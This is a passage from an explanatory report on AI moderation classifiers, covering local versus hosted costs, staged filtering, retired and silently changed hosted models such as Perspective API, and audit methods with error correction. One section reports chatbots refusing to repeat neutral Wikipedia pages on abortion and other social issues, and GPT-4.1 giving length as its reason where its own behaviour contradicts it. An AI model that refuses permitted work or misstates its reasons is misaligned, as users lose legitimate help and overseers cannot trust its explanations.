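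This also determines when quantisation saves time. Kadvani and colleagues cite tests in which 4-bit parameters made Qwen2.5 14B 2.1 times as fast on one text at a time, but made Gemma 3 12B only 1.02 times as fast on 256 texts at once. With a full batch, the card spends its time on arithmetic, which it still does at 16 bits. An operator who labels posts in bulk thus gains memory from this kind of quantisation, and very little speed. (Newer cards can also do the arithmetic itself at 4 bits, which does help.)

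*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b generated 4,844 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, with 64 simultaneous requests and prompts of about 256 tokens. At that rate, generating a 500-token trace for each of 100,000 posts, or 50 million tokens in total, would take 2.9 hours. The card used 25 watt-hours per million tokens, so the job would use 1.25 kilowatt-hours, which costs 15 cents at the American price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the computer would add 20% to 40% to the electricity use.

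When the model answers with a single token, nearly all the work is in reading the post. In the same study, gpt-oss-20b began its answer to an 8,192-token prompt after 0.52 seconds, so it read roughly 16,000 tokens a second. If each post and a short definition come to 300 tokens, 100,000 prompts contain 30 million tokens, which the card would read in about half an hour. This estimate comes from long prompts, and many short ones may run somewhat slower or faster.

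The table compares these figures with what the same work would have cost on three hosted models at the January 2026 prices that Knoop and Holtmann list.

| 100,000 posts | One-token answer | 500-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090: time | about 30 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090: electricity | about $0.03 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5 nano | $1.54 | $21.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | $7.70 | $107.50 |
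| Claude Opus 4.5 | $152.50 | $1,400 |

The one-token column is a lower bound for any service that doesn't let customers turn reasoning off completely, since customers pay for the trace even when the service hides it. Prices have changed since January, but the ratio between the columns is more stable. A trace multiplies the bill by about 9 to 14 for these three hosted models and makes the local run about six times as long.

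The electricity figures leave out the card, which has a list price of $2,000. An operator who asks for traces recovers that price after about 1.9 million posts compared with using GPT-5 mini, 9.4 million compared with GPT-5 nano, and 143,000 compared with Claude Opus 4.5. Knoop and Holtmann's abstract puts the break-even point at under four months for 30 million tokens a day, but that is against GPT-5 mini. Their table gives 292 days for an RTX 5090 against GPT-5 nano. A researcher labeling 10,000 posts once would pay $140 even with Claude, far less than the price of the card. At that scale, saving money is a poor reason to work locally, so the case has to rest on privacy or control over the model.

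These prices also exclude people's time. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied a Reddit community whose members run models at home, and found that a steep learning curve and fragmented software put people off. The choice of software can also affect speed. Kadvani and colleagues cite a test on a data-centre card in which one popular program, vLLM, ran gpt-oss-20b almost three times as fast as another, SGLang, with both at their default settings.

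A cheaper card can run gpt-oss-20b, but much more slowly. On the $500 RTX 5060 Ti, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, the model wrote 488 tokens a second, so the job with traces would take 28 hours. Lack of memory is probably part of the reason. The RTX 5090 was only about three times as fast as the cheaper card with the smaller Qwen3 8B, but ten times as fast with gpt-oss-20b. Once gpt-oss-20b has loaded, a 16-gigabyte card has little room left for the cache and can work on only a few posts at once. Doubling the number of requests from 32 to 64 didn't raise the speed, and the average wait for the first word grew from 8 to 22 seconds.

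Real traces also vary in length, and a few very long ones can dominate the total. In the rudeness test by Chou and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b hit the 10,000-token limit before finishing on 43 of about 1,300 posts, which added 330 tokens to the average. A lower limit would save time but leave more responses unfinished, and the operator would have to decide how to handle those posts.

Long policies affect the one-token case most. Bluesky's 3,000-word policy is about 4,000 tokens, and processing it again for each of 100,000 posts would take the RTX 5090 about seven hours. Most serving software can avoid this by reusing the cache for any opening text that all the prompts share. This requires the policy to come before the post, as it does in the gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE formats. Many hosted services discount repeated text on the same principle.

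A hosted service usually finishes a large batch sooner than local hardware because it can spread the requests over many machines. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) ran one benchmark on two Mistral models, and the hosted versions finished before any of the local setups, including Nvidia's H200. Per token, the hosted service was about as fast as the newest local cards for one model and slightly slower for the other.

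### Passing only the doubtful posts to a reasoning model

Speed also matters when a platform wants to check posts before they appear. In the test with 64 simultaneous requests, the model generated about 76 tokens a second for each post, so a 500-token trace would delay a post by nearly seven seconds. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that real-time filtering requires an answer within 100 milliseconds. They claim that CoPE-A-9B takes less than 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre card, so even a fast classifier may miss that target.

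Many platforms therefore work in stages. A fast classifier scores every post. The system publishes low-scoring posts, blocks or queues high-scoring ones, and passes only those in between to a slower model or a person. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, recommends pairing CoPE-B-A4B with a reasoning model in this way, and OpenAI gave similar advice when it released gpt-oss-safeguard.

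The saving depends on the share of posts f that the first stage finds doubtful:

$$\text{time per post} = t_{\text{fast}} + f \cdot t_{\text{reasoning}}$$

If 5% of the 100,000 posts are doubtful, the reasoning model writes 5,000 traces. On the RTX 5090 that takes 9 minutes, and the whole job takes about 40 minutes instead of 2.9 hours. Both models could share a 24-gigabyte card, since a 9-billion-parameter classifier at 4 bits needs about 5 gigabytes and gpt-oss-20b about 14. The operator could instead send the 5,000 posts to Claude Opus 4.5 for $70. A small model then only has to identify the posts it can't classify reliably, rather than match the frontier on every post. The drawback for a clinic or anyone else with confidential text is that the messages sent out would probably be the most sensitive ones.

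The second stage can correct only the posts it receives. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 posts are violations, and the fast classifier confidently flags 700 of them, marks 250 as doubtful and confidently clears 50. A reasoning model that catches 90% of the doubtful violations brings the total to 925. A perfect one would bring it to only 950, because the other 50 never reach the second stage.

The arrangement therefore needs a first stage whose wrong answers tend to have middling scores. Models that answer without reasoning first usually do better on this than models that reason, but there are exceptions such as Qwen3Guard, which makes confident errors. Zentropi warns that CoPE-B-A4B puts more of its probability on its chosen answer than CoPE-A-9B did, so thresholds from the older model don't carry over. With the old thresholds, fewer posts would count as doubtful, and more mistakes would probably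 bypass the second stage. An operator can measure this by having people label a random sample of the posts that the first stage cleared. The sample has to be large, because in the example the 50 missed violations would be spread among more than 90,000 harmless posts.

### How far small models trail in general

Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, but none tested moderation. In 2025 Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models that fit on a single top consumer graphics card and another to the best models of any kind, then measured the gap between them. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, about 7.4 months on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' votes.

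A newer estimate from Epoch AI covers open-weight models of any size, most of them too large for a consumer graphics card. These models trailed the frontier by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's previous analysis. The gap on its combined index of capabilities was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up with an earlier proprietary model as long as the proprietary model isn't significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

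Epoch AI didn't repeat the consumer-card estimate in its 2026 analysis, and its table has no index score for gpt-oss-20b or Gemma 4 31B. The hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a model small enough for a 32-gigabyte card at 4 bits, scores 144.9. It came out in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a single model can't establish a trend, but this comparison gives no sign that the lag for consumer cards has shrunk much below the 2025 range.

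Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind proprietary ones, because developers can tune their models to the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It also found that the lag had grown since January 2025. Some of the difference between public and private results may be due to hosting companies' faulty setups, which could have lowered the open-weight models' scores on the private tests. Epoch AI expects small models in particular to be tuned to benchmarks.

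A lag in months is a poor guide to the difference in points on a particular task, because that difference also depends on how fast the best models are improving at it. Suppose a small model is eight months behind. If the best models gain 1 point a year at recognising threats, because they already catch nearly all of them, the small model trails by less than a point, which label noise would hide. If they gain 45 points a year at applying rules with exceptions, it trails by 30. The classification tests show a similar spread. gpt-oss-20b was within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Bluesky threats, while its safeguard version trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on SafePyramid's interacting rules.

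Newer frontier models aren't always better at moderation. GPT-4o's recall on Reddit comments fell by 11 points between two releases in 2024. General benchmarks also don't measure how much a small model gains from 8,000 labelled examples of one community's decisions.

These lags are all measured against models that outsiders can test. Companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. Unreleased models don't matter to someone choosing between products, but they do affect how close an outsider's tools can come to a company's own. On OpenAI's test with several policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b kept up with GPT-5, which customers could buy, but not with the unreleased Safety Reasoner.

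## What happens when research relies on a hosted classifier

A hosted classifier can be worse for research than a local one that is equally accurate and costs the same, because its owner decides when to change it or shut it down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and on 31 December Jigsaw will close Perspective API, the free toxicity scorer that researchers have relied on since 2017.

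Jigsaw writes in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced, that demand for this kind of standalone tool has fallen, and that it is turning to new challenges. Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool.

### How Perspective became the standard

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested the tool itself, for example as a baseline for other classifiers, and another 18 were critiques. In the remaining 140, researchers used Perspective as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter toxic text out of training data. Perspective's errors therefore became errors in the findings of those 140 papers.

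Researchers had good reasons to choose Perspective, which was free, answered in a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document such tools, and Google's name gave it credibility. It also did better than academic hate-speech classifiers on real posts, though it still did badly in absolute terms. Once benchmarks used it, researchers who chose a different classifier could not compare their results with earlier work, so Perspective stayed popular whether or not it was the most accurate choice.

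Many researchers also used the score to measure things other than toxicity. When one team compared it with human labels for political incivility in congressional tweets, its F1 was 0.33 or lower at every threshold. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was also inconsistent. Publicly, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if either was true.

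### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers and didn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the prompts and use Perspective to score what it writes next.

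When the dataset came out in 2020, 21,744 of the prompts scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic". In February 2023, 11,676 did. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The texts were the same, so the whole change came from the classifier.

A more lenient classifier does little harm to a ranking if it scores every model on the same day. HELM, a benchmark that ranked 37 language models, instead scored each model's output when the model joined and kept that score. Perspective therefore scored early entrants more strictly than later ones. Rescoring the outputs, less than six months after HELM began, changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the rank of 24, so at least 11 moved only because others did. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from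 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Small changes could move a model many places because many scores were nearly equal, but the least toxic models mostly kept their ranks.

Rescoring only the models' outputs leaves another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, which they sort by the scores published in 2020. About half of the "toxic" prompts no longer counted as toxic under the 2023 version. Milder prompts tend to draw milder replies, so the models looked safer than they would have on prompts that the 2023 version scored as toxic.

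### Biases that outsiders could measure but not explain

Anyone with access could test Perspective for bias by sending it similar texts and comparing the scores. Hartmann and colleagues collect several results. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. The tool also flagged African-American English disproportionately often.

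The last bias has several possible causes. The annotators may not have known the dialect, Jigsaw may have told them to label certain words as toxic regardless of who was speaking, or the training data may have contained the dialect mostly in quarrels. Each cause needs a different remedy, but any of them could produce the same pattern of scores. Outsiders can't tell them apart because Jigsaw didn't adequately document who the annotators were, what it told them and which texts they saw.

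Jigsaw published some of Perspective's failures itself, which few companies do, and the faults of Perspective's closed competitors are harder to study. The amount of criticism Perspective received is therefore not evidence that it was worse than those competitors.

### Hosted language models disappear sooner

GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months, compared with almost ten years for Perspective. The table shows what has happened to some of the proprietary models from the tests described earlier, according to OpenAI's list of retirements and Google's Gemini changelog.

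| Test | Proprietary model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts (Chou and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Shuts down 11 December 2026 |
| | GPT-4o | Shuts down 14 January 2027 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open only to people who have used Gemini 2.5 models before |
| Bluesky posts (Majumdar and colleagues) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google sends requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Subtle hate | GPT-5 mini | Shuts down 11 December 2026 |
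| Southeast Asian languages | o3 | Shuts down 11 December 2026 |
| European Portuguese | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Shut down 1 June 2026 |

The OpenAI dates apply to its standard service, while Chou and colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure. Even so, outsiders will soon be unable to rerun the proprietary models in most of these comparisons, though anyone who has kept the files of the open-weight models can still run those.

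OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave customers six months' notice for GPT-5 and three for GPT-4o.

Redirected requests are especially risky because they still return an answer. A researcher who reruns the second Bluesky test with "gemini-3.5-flash" will get labels from a different model, and will find out only by reading Google's changelog. The effect could be large or small. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of Claude Opus judged the same 24 scientific papers. When both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the prompt never reduced the gap below 43 percentage points. Those two versions are further apart than Gemini 3.5 and 3.6,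 and judging papers isn't moderation, but the experiment shows that a prompt developed for one version can give very different results with another.

Many published studies used hosted models that have since been shut down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those 20,575, 34% used at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026, and 1,348 (about 7%) used only models that had been shut down. Only 14% of model mentions gave the exact version, so readers often can't tell which model produced a result. In biomedical research, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports a median of 538 days between a paper's publication and the retirement of a model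 it used.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Providers offer dated versions of some models to protect customers from silent updates. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this protection on a dated version of GPT-4.1. The model decided how much to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts a year later. Founders from elite universities received more money both times, by 0.47 standard deviations in the first round and 0.37 in the second.

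A joint test of nine such effects suggests that the model's behaviour changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the study's strictest test. Five weeks later, a third run showed no detectable change. Over the same five weeks, the advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88, and that change passed the strictest test. Facchini repeated each model only once over that interval, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs of an unchanged model. The evidence that models change while keeping the same name is therefore much weaker than the evidence for differences between versions, such as the 11-point drop in GPT-4o's recall on Reddit comments.

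A provider can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Facchini found that OpenAI acknowledges changing its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can alter the same model's output. Providers can also change safety filters. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable the model for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with the same parameters and a new filter. A study that used the model in both May and July could have tested two different systems under one name.

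For moderation, a new refusal may matter more than a shift in an average, because a classifier that starts refusing leaves posts unlabelled, probably the more alarming ones. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model began refusing two test questions between June and August, although its name had not changed.

### Less control over randomness

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which makes its labels much more repeatable.

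Some providers are withdrawing this control. Google deprecated the temperature setting for Gemini in July 2026, along with two related ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't accept a temperature at all. Suppose such a model would call a borderline post a violation in 60% of runs. Two runs will then disagree with probability

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

Taking the majority of five runs costs five times as much and still gives the less common answer 32% of the time.

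### What a downloaded model fixes

Nobody else can change, replace or withdraw a model file on a researcher's own disk. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, lets others confirm that they have the same file. Researchers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company lose some of this protection. Together AI, one such company, withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-use service in May 2026, which ended Facchini's access to the model through that service. But DeepSeek had published the parameters, so the model could still be run by another host or on a large enough machine.

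Keeping the old model also lets a researcher separate changes in the posts from changes in the classifier. Write F for the share of a forum's posts that a given version flags in a given year. If a study used an old version in 2023 and a new one in 2026, the measured change has two parts:

$$F_{\text{new}}^{2026} - F_{\text{old}}^{2023} = \left(F_{\text{old}}^{2026} - F_{\text{old}}^{2023}\right) + \left(F_{\text{new}}^{2026} - F_{\text{old}}^{2026}\right)$$

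When a provider replaces a hosted classifier, the change in the share of posts flagged combines the change in the posts, as the old version measures it, with the change in the classifier. Suppose the old version flagged 8% of a forum's posts in 2023 and the new one flags 5% in 2026. If the old version would flag 10% of the 2026 posts, the forum has become more hostile and the classifier more lenient, even though the lower rate makes the forum look calmer. Researchers can find this out only by running the old version on the new posts, which is impossible once the provider has replaced it.

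The best remaining substitute for Perspective is an archive of its scores. Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results, so that developers can compare new classifiers with it on the same texts. The archive can't provide scores for new texts. It also records the time of each request but not the model version, which Perspective doesn't report. If Jigsaw updated the model during those months, the archive mixes scores from two versions, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell.

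### What a downloaded model leaves unsolved

Running a classifier locally does not fix a vague definition of harm. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Researchers can choose their own definition with models that take a written policy as input, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Others still cannot repeat a study that publishes the model's checksum but not the exact policy.

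Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data secret. A researcher can measure a downloaded model's biases and run experiments that a hosted service doesn't allow, such as retraining the model on different labels to see whether a bias shrinks. Such experiments may show how to reduce the bias, but not which texts or annotators caused it.

A frozen model also becomes outdated as people invent new slurs and coded phrases, so Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective. An old model that misses the new terms will make a forum look less toxic than it is, which weakens the comparison between years described above. An operator can add new terms to the policy or fine-tune the model. Either change creates a new version of the classifier, but the operator knows when it happened and can run both versions on the same posts.

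A model run locally can still give different results between runs, even at a temperature of zero. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the number of texts a graphics card processes at once can change the rounding and the order of addition.

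Such differences are tiny, and for a one-word answer they matter only when "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable. They can matter more in a reasoning model, because one changed token early in a trace can change the later reasoning and sometimes the verdict. A researcher can limit the variation by fixing the hardware, software version and batch size. Processing posts one at a time removes the effect of batch size but loses most of the speed that makes a consumer card practical for 100,000 posts.

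## Auditing a moderation system with a local model

An independent audit of AI moderation tests a system's decisions without relying on the company that runs it. The auditor may be a regulator, a university group or a newspaper, and usually sees only the system's inputs and outputs. A classifier on the auditor's own machine can help with two jobs.

An auditor can use a local model to search for moderation errors. The model labels a large sample of posts under the platform's published policy, and people read the posts where its label and the platform's decision differ. A post that the model flags but the platform left up may be a missed violation, and a post that the model passes but the platform took down may be a wrongful removal. Finding wrongful removals requires access to removed posts, which most platforms don't publish.

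The auditor also tests consistency by running the same policy on posts from different months, or about different groups, and checking whether the platform departs from the policy more often for some months or groups than others. This requires a classifier that stays the same throughout, which favours a downloaded model.

Two published audits show how such work goes. Neither used a local model to label posts.

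### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five moderation services that other websites can plug into, using more than five million queries sent between March and August 2024. In the main experiment, each service labelled texts from four public datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open hostility, while SBIC and ToxiGen contain mostly implied hate. A language model wrote many of the ToxiGen texts. The table shows the percentage of hateful texts each service missed, then the percentage of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

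| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 | 25 / 13 | 52 / 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 | 53 / 9 | 33 / 6 |
| Perspective API | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 | 55 / 22 | 75 / 1 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 | 42 / 32 | 64 / 16 |
| Google Natural Language API | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 | 22 / 50 | 36 / 39 |

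OpenAI's 33% figure on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The paper also reports 70.3% accuracy on that test, and half the texts were hateful, so OpenAI's endpoint must have missed about 54% of the hateful ones. If so, only Google caught more than half of the hateful texts, and it also flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

Results depend heavily on the dataset. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which its own developer published, but missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. Averages also hide differences between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

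A second experiment tested consistency without labels. The researchers took about 35,000 sentences that mention a minority group and replaced the group's name with that of a majority group. A service that treats the groups alike should give both versions about the same score. Most minority terms raised the hate score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the services' apparent errors. Depending on the service, they rejected the dataset's label for 7% to 12% of the misses and 2% to 13% of the false alarms. Some of the errors in the table are therefore labeling mistakes. An auditor who uses a model's labels in place of human ones should expect more labeling mistakes.

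A local model would let the auditor use fresh posts, which no developer could have trained on, without paying people to label them all. It wouldn't have made this audit much faster, because the auditor still has to query the service under test. Some services accepted only one query a second, and for two of them one experiment took two weeks of continuous requests.

### An audit every two weeks

A single audit goes out of date when the provider changes the system. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a tool that repeats an audit every two weeks. The tool measures what chatbots refuse to write, so its results are not direct evidence about the removal of users' posts.

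The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so they expected few refusals and didn't need to label each page as harmful or harmless. In summer 2025 the refusal rate ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China.

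Some refusal rates changed without announcement. GPT-4.1's rate on Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August, and GPT-5's rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in early September. But the researchers kept only about ten pages per topic, and the rise on abortion came from two pages.

A chatbot may also refuse a page in one run and repeat it in the next. To check for this, the researchers ran several pages 100 times each after GPT-4.1 had also begun refusing more pages on abortion. GPT-4.1 openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and gave evasive answers the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and "Anti-abortion movements", which it had never refused in the regular runs, 75 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. The refusals were clearly not isolated accidents, but the repeated runs can't show when they began, because the researchers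 had no such runs from before the rise.

Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating queries to measure random variation could multiply this cost by a hundred.

A small local model could help by recognising refusals. The researchers detected refusals using lists of phrases such as "I can't repeat", and had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. Their refusal rates also leave out replies that seem to comply but shorten or alter the text. A classifier could count those replies, if the auditor first checked how often it was right.

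### From flagged posts to violations

An auditor may want to know what share of the posts on a platform break its rules. The share that a classifier flags is a poor answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If π is the true share of violations, then

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for π gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

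$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a local model flags 8% of posts and has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is then 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%. If the specificity is 97%, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.82, or 6.1%. A two-point error in specificity changes the result by more than half. Sensitivity matters much less here, since raising it from 85% to 95% lowers the first estimate only from 3.75% to 3.3%.

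For an audit, knowing the model's error rates matters more than matching frontier performance. If the true violation rate is 3.75%, a frontier model with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag 5.5% of posts. An auditor who reported that figure uncorrected would overstate violations by nearly half. The weaker local model gives the right rate once the auditor corrects for its errors. The same correction works for the frontier model until its provider changes the model.

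To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of posts that the model has also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the size of that sample affects the result. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\, s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2\, s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}$$

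Here s₁ is the sensitivity, s₀ the specificity and f the flagged rate. The model labels n posts, and the human-labelled sample contains m₀ harmless posts and m₁ violations. When violations are rare, the middle term is by far the largest, so the estimate's precision depends mostly on how many harmless posts people label.

The table applies this to the example with a true rate of 3.75%, assuming people can label 1,000 posts and the model can label 100,000.

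| Use of the 1,000 human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Label random posts and use no model | ±1.2 points |
| Measure the model's error rates on random posts, then correct its flagged rate | ±1.8 points |
| Label 500 posts that the model flagged and 500 that it passed | ±0.7 points |

The correction does worse here than using no model at all. According to the condition Lee and colleagues derive, the model would need a specificity of about 98% for the correction to do better. They also compared seven language models as judges of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

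In the last row of the table, the model only sorts the posts into flagged and unflagged groups, and people measure the share of violations in each. About 40% of the flagged posts and 0.6% of the unflagged posts are violations, and weighting these shares by group size gives 3.75% again. This method is the best of the three for a single audit, but it needs new labels for each new set of posts because both shares change with the violation rate.

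The correction still works when the violation rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is therefore most useful to an auditor who wants to use one set of human labels to check fifty communities, or a new batch of posts every month.

### When the error rates change

Error rates often differ between the labelled sample and the posts under audit. In the second Bluesky test, Gemma 4 31B had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 97.7% on random posts, but 88% and 84% on posts that resembled moderated ones. About 35% of the posts resembling moderated ones were violations, so Gemma would have flagged about 41% of them. An auditor who corrected the 41% with the error rates from random posts would conclude that 60% were violations.

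Differences in the model's accuracy between groups can reverse an audit's finding. Suppose two groups of users each break the rules in 3.75% of their posts. The auditor's model has a specificity of 95% for one group and 92% for the other, perhaps because it mistakes a dialect for abuse. If the auditor assumed 95% for both, they would estimate violation rates of 3.75% and 7.4%. If the platform removed 6% of the second group's posts, the platform would look too lenient towards that group, although it had removed far more posts than broke the rules.

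The formula magnifies such mistakes. An error of d in the specificity changes the estimate by about d divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the distortion is larger for less accurate models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in real data where a correction for judge error made the more accurate of two models look less accurate. Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large graded the two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. The correction used the same error rates for both models and produced a confident estimate of their difference with the wrong sign. On mathematics questions, Gemma's figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so a judge can be consistent across models on one subject but not on another.

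Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for everything being compared, and assuming they are the same only if there is no sign that they differ. But a small sample may not reveal a real difference. An auditor who compares eight groups, as Hartmann and colleagues did, would need eight human-labelled samples and would lose much of the saving from using the model.

### Mistakes that both systems make

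An auditor who reads only the posts on which the two systems disagree will never see a violation that both of them missed. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are violations and the platform misses 200. The auditor's model has a sensitivity of 85%, so if its mistakes were unrelated to the platform's, it would catch 170 of the 200. If it tends to miss the same violations, it might catch only 80. An auditor who assumed independent mistakes would estimate that the platform had missed 94 violations, less than half the real number.

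An auditor who relied on gpt-oss-20b would probably overlook many of the hateful posts that the commercial services miss. All five services had trouble with implied hate, and gpt-oss-20b caught only about 11% of the veiled hostile posts in SoftHateBench. An extreme case of this overlap is the use of Perspective both to filter a language model's training text and to grade the finished model, which Hartmann and colleagues describe in their later review of the tool. Hate that Perspective didn't recognise could pass both checks.

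Choosing a model from another developer may reduce the overlap but can't rule it out, so people also have to read posts that both systems passed. In the example, those more than 90,000 posts include 120 violations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Reviewers can find shared misses more efficiently by lowering the model's threshold and reading the posts it nearly flagged, or by starting from complaints by the people the abuse targets. They still need a random sample to estimate how common shared misses are.

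Another objection is that the model's reasoning trace, however readable, may not explain its verdict. The experiments on reasoning support this, and Dai and colleagues found something similar in the reasons chatbots give for refusing. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, yet in more than 380 cases it repeated pages longer than one it had refused to repeat because of length. But an audit doesn't have to rely on the trace. The auditor can publish the post, the rule, the platform's decision and the judgement of the people who checked it. To test what the model's verdict depends on, the auditor can change the group named in the post, or one clause of the policy, and run the model again.

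A small model may also fail on the cases that a platform and its critics argue about, since these tend to be hard. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to show. If people have confirmed 300 wrongful removals, it doesn't matter that a weak model found them. But if a weak model finds few errors, that is poor evidence that the platform makes few. When a policy's exceptions interact, a small model may not even be useful for finding possible errors. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b failed almost completely when it had to apply such a policy as a whole, so most of its disagreements with a platform could be its own mistakes.

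### What EU law requires

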